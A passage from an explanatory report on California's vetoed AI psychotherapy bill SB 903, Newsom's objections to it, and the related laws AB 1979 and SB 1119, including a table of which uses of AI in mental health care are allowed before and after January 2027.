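The protection also applied only to enforcement "under this chapter". If Priya had read the plan, recognised that it was harmful and failed to warn Luis, her board could still have disciplined her under the ordinary rules of her profession.

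## The veto and the rules that apply now

Newsom vetoed SB 903 on the last day he had to act on the year's bills. He also signed several AI bills that day, including limits on the use of AI in patient care (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). AB 1979, a law on AI in health care, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will cover some of what SB 903 would have covered. Another new law, SB 1119, protects children who use companion chatbots.

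### Newsom's objections

In his veto message, Newsom called SB 903 "overly broad". He objected that its definition of psychotherapy services would capture general-purpose AI systems and that the bill would require "routine screening determinations to receive direct approval".

The first objection applies mainly to the review rule, most of which was not limited to clinics. Section 4989.83(a) gave Newsom another argument. In the enrolled text that GovBuddy reproduces, it allowed anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy services to use AI only for administrative or supplementary support, and the bill did not define "facilitates". If a general assistant finds a user a therapist and helps her prepare for each session, its maker is arguably facilitating psychotherapy. But the bill defined both kinds of support as tasks that assist a licensed professional, so helping the patient may not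 have qualified.

A court would probably have avoided such a strange result. But the bill's statement of purpose mentioned protecting consumers from "unregulated artificial intelligence systems", which a regulator could have cited to support a broad reading. Newsom was therefore right that the text created a risk for general-purpose systems, although it did not clearly cover them. Legislators could have exempted assistants not designed or marketed for mental health. The drawback of that exemption is that people in crisis confide in those assistants too.

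Newsom's objection about screening was accurate for decisions about urgency but not for scoring a questionnaire. The bill treated moving a patient up the waiting list the same as moving her down, although wrongly moving her down is usually more dangerous. SB 1120, the 2024 law on health insurers, requires a licensed professional to make the decision only when an insurer denies, delays or modifies care. A similar limit in SB 903 would have answered much of the objection and still protected patients where they most needed it.

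Breadth alone does not explain which bills Newsom vetoed. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", but Newsom signed it on the day he vetoed SB 903.

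It is unclear whether Padilla or the bill's sponsors have publicly answered the veto message. Before the veto, Joy Alafia of the marriage and family therapists' association said in a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office that Californians deserved "reasonable AI standards" under which AI could "complement, not replace" a licensed clinician. Her statement addresses the complaint that the bill was hostile to AI, but not Newsom's point about general-purpose systems.

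Unions that had not sponsored SB 903 were mostly pleased with Newsom's decisions. He had signed seven of the nine AI bills on their list and vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers, according to Johnson. SB 903 may not have been one of those two, since its union sponsor, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, is not among the unions Johnson names as backing the list. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said unions still had work to do "to regulate AI in healthcare and demand human oversight of these technologies".

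### AB 1979 and AI in health care

Newsom signed AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud's guide for therapists, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, an article by Paubox, which sells secure email to health care providers, explains the bill as it stood before he signed it. AI may not independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, but it may support or inform their work. The licensing boards enforce the rule, and the Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board handles violations by physicians.

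AB 1979 applies to every health profession, while SB 903 was limited to psychotherapy. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) compared the two bills in August, when both were still before the Legislature. Its staff had worried that earlier versions of AB 1979, which barred AI from replacing a licensee's "professional judgement", might conflict with SB 903, but they thought recent amendments had fixed the problem. Opponents complained that AB 1979 failed to distinguish AI that informs a clinical decision from AI that replaces it. Paubox's account of the bill includes that distinction, although a clinic may find it hard to apply.

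The two measures overlap most on diagnosis and treatment. Diagnosing depression generally requires a licence, so AB 1979 should prevent a clinic from letting AI do it alone. It should also apply to the clinic in Bakersfield whose software sends Luis a treatment plan that no professional has approved. Detecting emotions does not in itself require a licence, so AB 1979 probably does not restrict it. Triage is harder to classify, because a hospital could argue that ranking patients by questionnaire scores is clerical work, and a regulator could reply that deciding how long a depressed patient can safely wait is a clinical judgement.

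The word "independently" also makes AB 1979 more permissive than SB 903. Padilla deleted a similar word from SB 903 in July. Under AB 1979, clinics may be able to argue that software is not acting independently if a therapist is nominally in charge. Suppose Daniel's therapist chooses his chatbot, sets its limits and reads the transcripts the next day. SB 903 would probably have required her to approve each reply before he saw it. Under AB 1979, the clinic could reasonably argue that the chatbot is supporting her work. This arrangement is close to what TechNet and the Chamber had asked for.

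It is unclear whether AB 1979 binds a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public and employs no clinicians. If it does, it could settle the question AB 489 left open, because a person would need a licence to do the work of a chatbot that treats a user's depression. But Paubox's advice is for health care organisations, and the boards' ordinary powers are over licence holders, so the law may in practice restrict clinics far more than app companies.

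AB 1979's rule covers what AI does in patient care. It does not replace SB 903's ban on advertising chatbots as therapy or its requirement that patients consent to AI recording.

### SB 1119 and children's chatbots

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September, 20 days before he vetoed SB 903. The law adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires operators to undergo independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale. He signed two other laws on children's online safety the same day, one of which bans addictive features on certain platforms for users under 16. SB 1119 is consistent with his promise of a new children's bill when he vetoed AB 1064 the year before.

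The audits address a weakness in SB 243, which does not require outside checks that an operator's suicide and self-harm protocol works. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors test. Auditors would learn much more by posing as a distressed 14-year-old for several weeks than by reading a company's policies.

SB 1119 also lets "a child who suffers an actual harm" from a violation, or a parent or guardian acting for the child, sue. None of the other AI and privacy bills in WilmerHale's review of the session created a similar right to sue; they left enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General. SB 903 would have left enforcement to the licensing boards.

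Under California's default rule, SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a law can set later dates for particular duties. SB 1119 adds no protections for adults, so the woman in Fresno who asks the "Psychologist" character about her depression will have the same protection under SB 243 as before.

### What companies and therapists may do

The table shows the legal status of the main uses of AI in December 2026 and what may change in January. It covers only AI that has no federal clearance and patients or users who are adults.

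| Use of AI | December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a companion chatbot as "AI therapy" without implying a licence | Probably allowed, but open to challenge under the older practice statutes | The same, unless AB 1979 binds companies outside health care |
| Selling the same chatbot as "AI psychotherapy" | Risky, because the law reserves "psychotherapy" to licence holders | No change |
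| Scoring a depression questionnaire | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Ranking a hospital's new patients by urgency, with no human check | Not expressly prohibited | Uncertain under AB 1979 |
| Sending a clinic's patient a treatment plan that no professional has read | Needs an AI disclaimer, and may break older laws | Probably prohibited |
| Recording a therapy session to draft a note | Allowed if everyone recorded consents | No change |

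A company that markets its chatbot as "AI therapy" should make clear that users are talking to software that has no licence. If it claims that the chatbot treats depression, it risks a case for unlicensed practice, and it will need evidence for the claim if the state accuses it of false advertising. SB 243's crisis protocol and AB 2089's confidentiality rules may also apply.

SB 903 would have ended this uncertainty by clearly prohibiting the label. Without the bill, a cautious company may avoid the word "therapy" while a less careful competitor uses it and waits to see whether anyone objects.

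When screening patients, a hospital may use AI to ask questions, add up scores and, for now, rank patients. If generative AI writes to patients about their clinical information, AB 3030's disclaimer rule applies. Insurers have less freedom because of SB 1120. The Attorney General's warning about using AI to make treatment decisions still stands.

Paubox advises health care organisations to find each point where AI affects a clinical decision, confirm that a licensed person keeps authority there, and document that oversight before January. For Maria's hospital, this would mean naming a professional who can change the intake bot's rankings and recording when she does. SB 903 would also have required her to approve each ranking.

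A therapist may use an AI scribe to write notes if everyone in the session agrees to the recording and the vendor keeps the audio confidential. She does not have to mention AI when she asks for consent, though doing so is the safest way to avoid a dispute later. A psychologist must also check the draft.

Another 2026 bill, SB 690, changes part of the state's wiretapping law but is unlikely to help a therapist who records without consent. According to WilmerHale, it removes individuals' right to sue over "pen register" and "trap and trace" violations, which involve collecting details such as the number dialled rather than the contents of a communication. The patients suing Sutter Health and MemorialCare rely on section 632, which covers the conversation itself.

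### Federal policy, the override and 2027

The governor made his final decisions during a dispute over who should regulate AI. In late September, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours industry self-regulation over government oversight. WilmerHale presents this as the opposite of California's approach. The endorsement did not override any state law, so the California rules still apply.

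The Legislature does not appear to have tried to override the veto. On 4 December, CalMatters still listed the veto as awaiting consideration in the Senate, with no vote recorded. SB 903 had already expired on 30 November, when the two-year session ended under the state constitution.

Reviving the bill would therefore require introducing a new one once the next Legislature convenes on 7 December. It is unclear whether Padilla plans to introduce one. A new bill would go to a different governor, since Newsom leaves office in January. CBS News' *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026) reports that he plans to stay involved with legislative leaders until then to help prevent a full policy reset under his successor.

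The advertising ban would be the easiest part to bring back. Neither of Newsom's specific objections applies strongly to it, and opponents put far more effort into fighting the rules for clinicians. The review rule would need more redrafting, because legislators would have to decide what it should require beyond AB 1979 and whether to give the boards time to enforce that law first.
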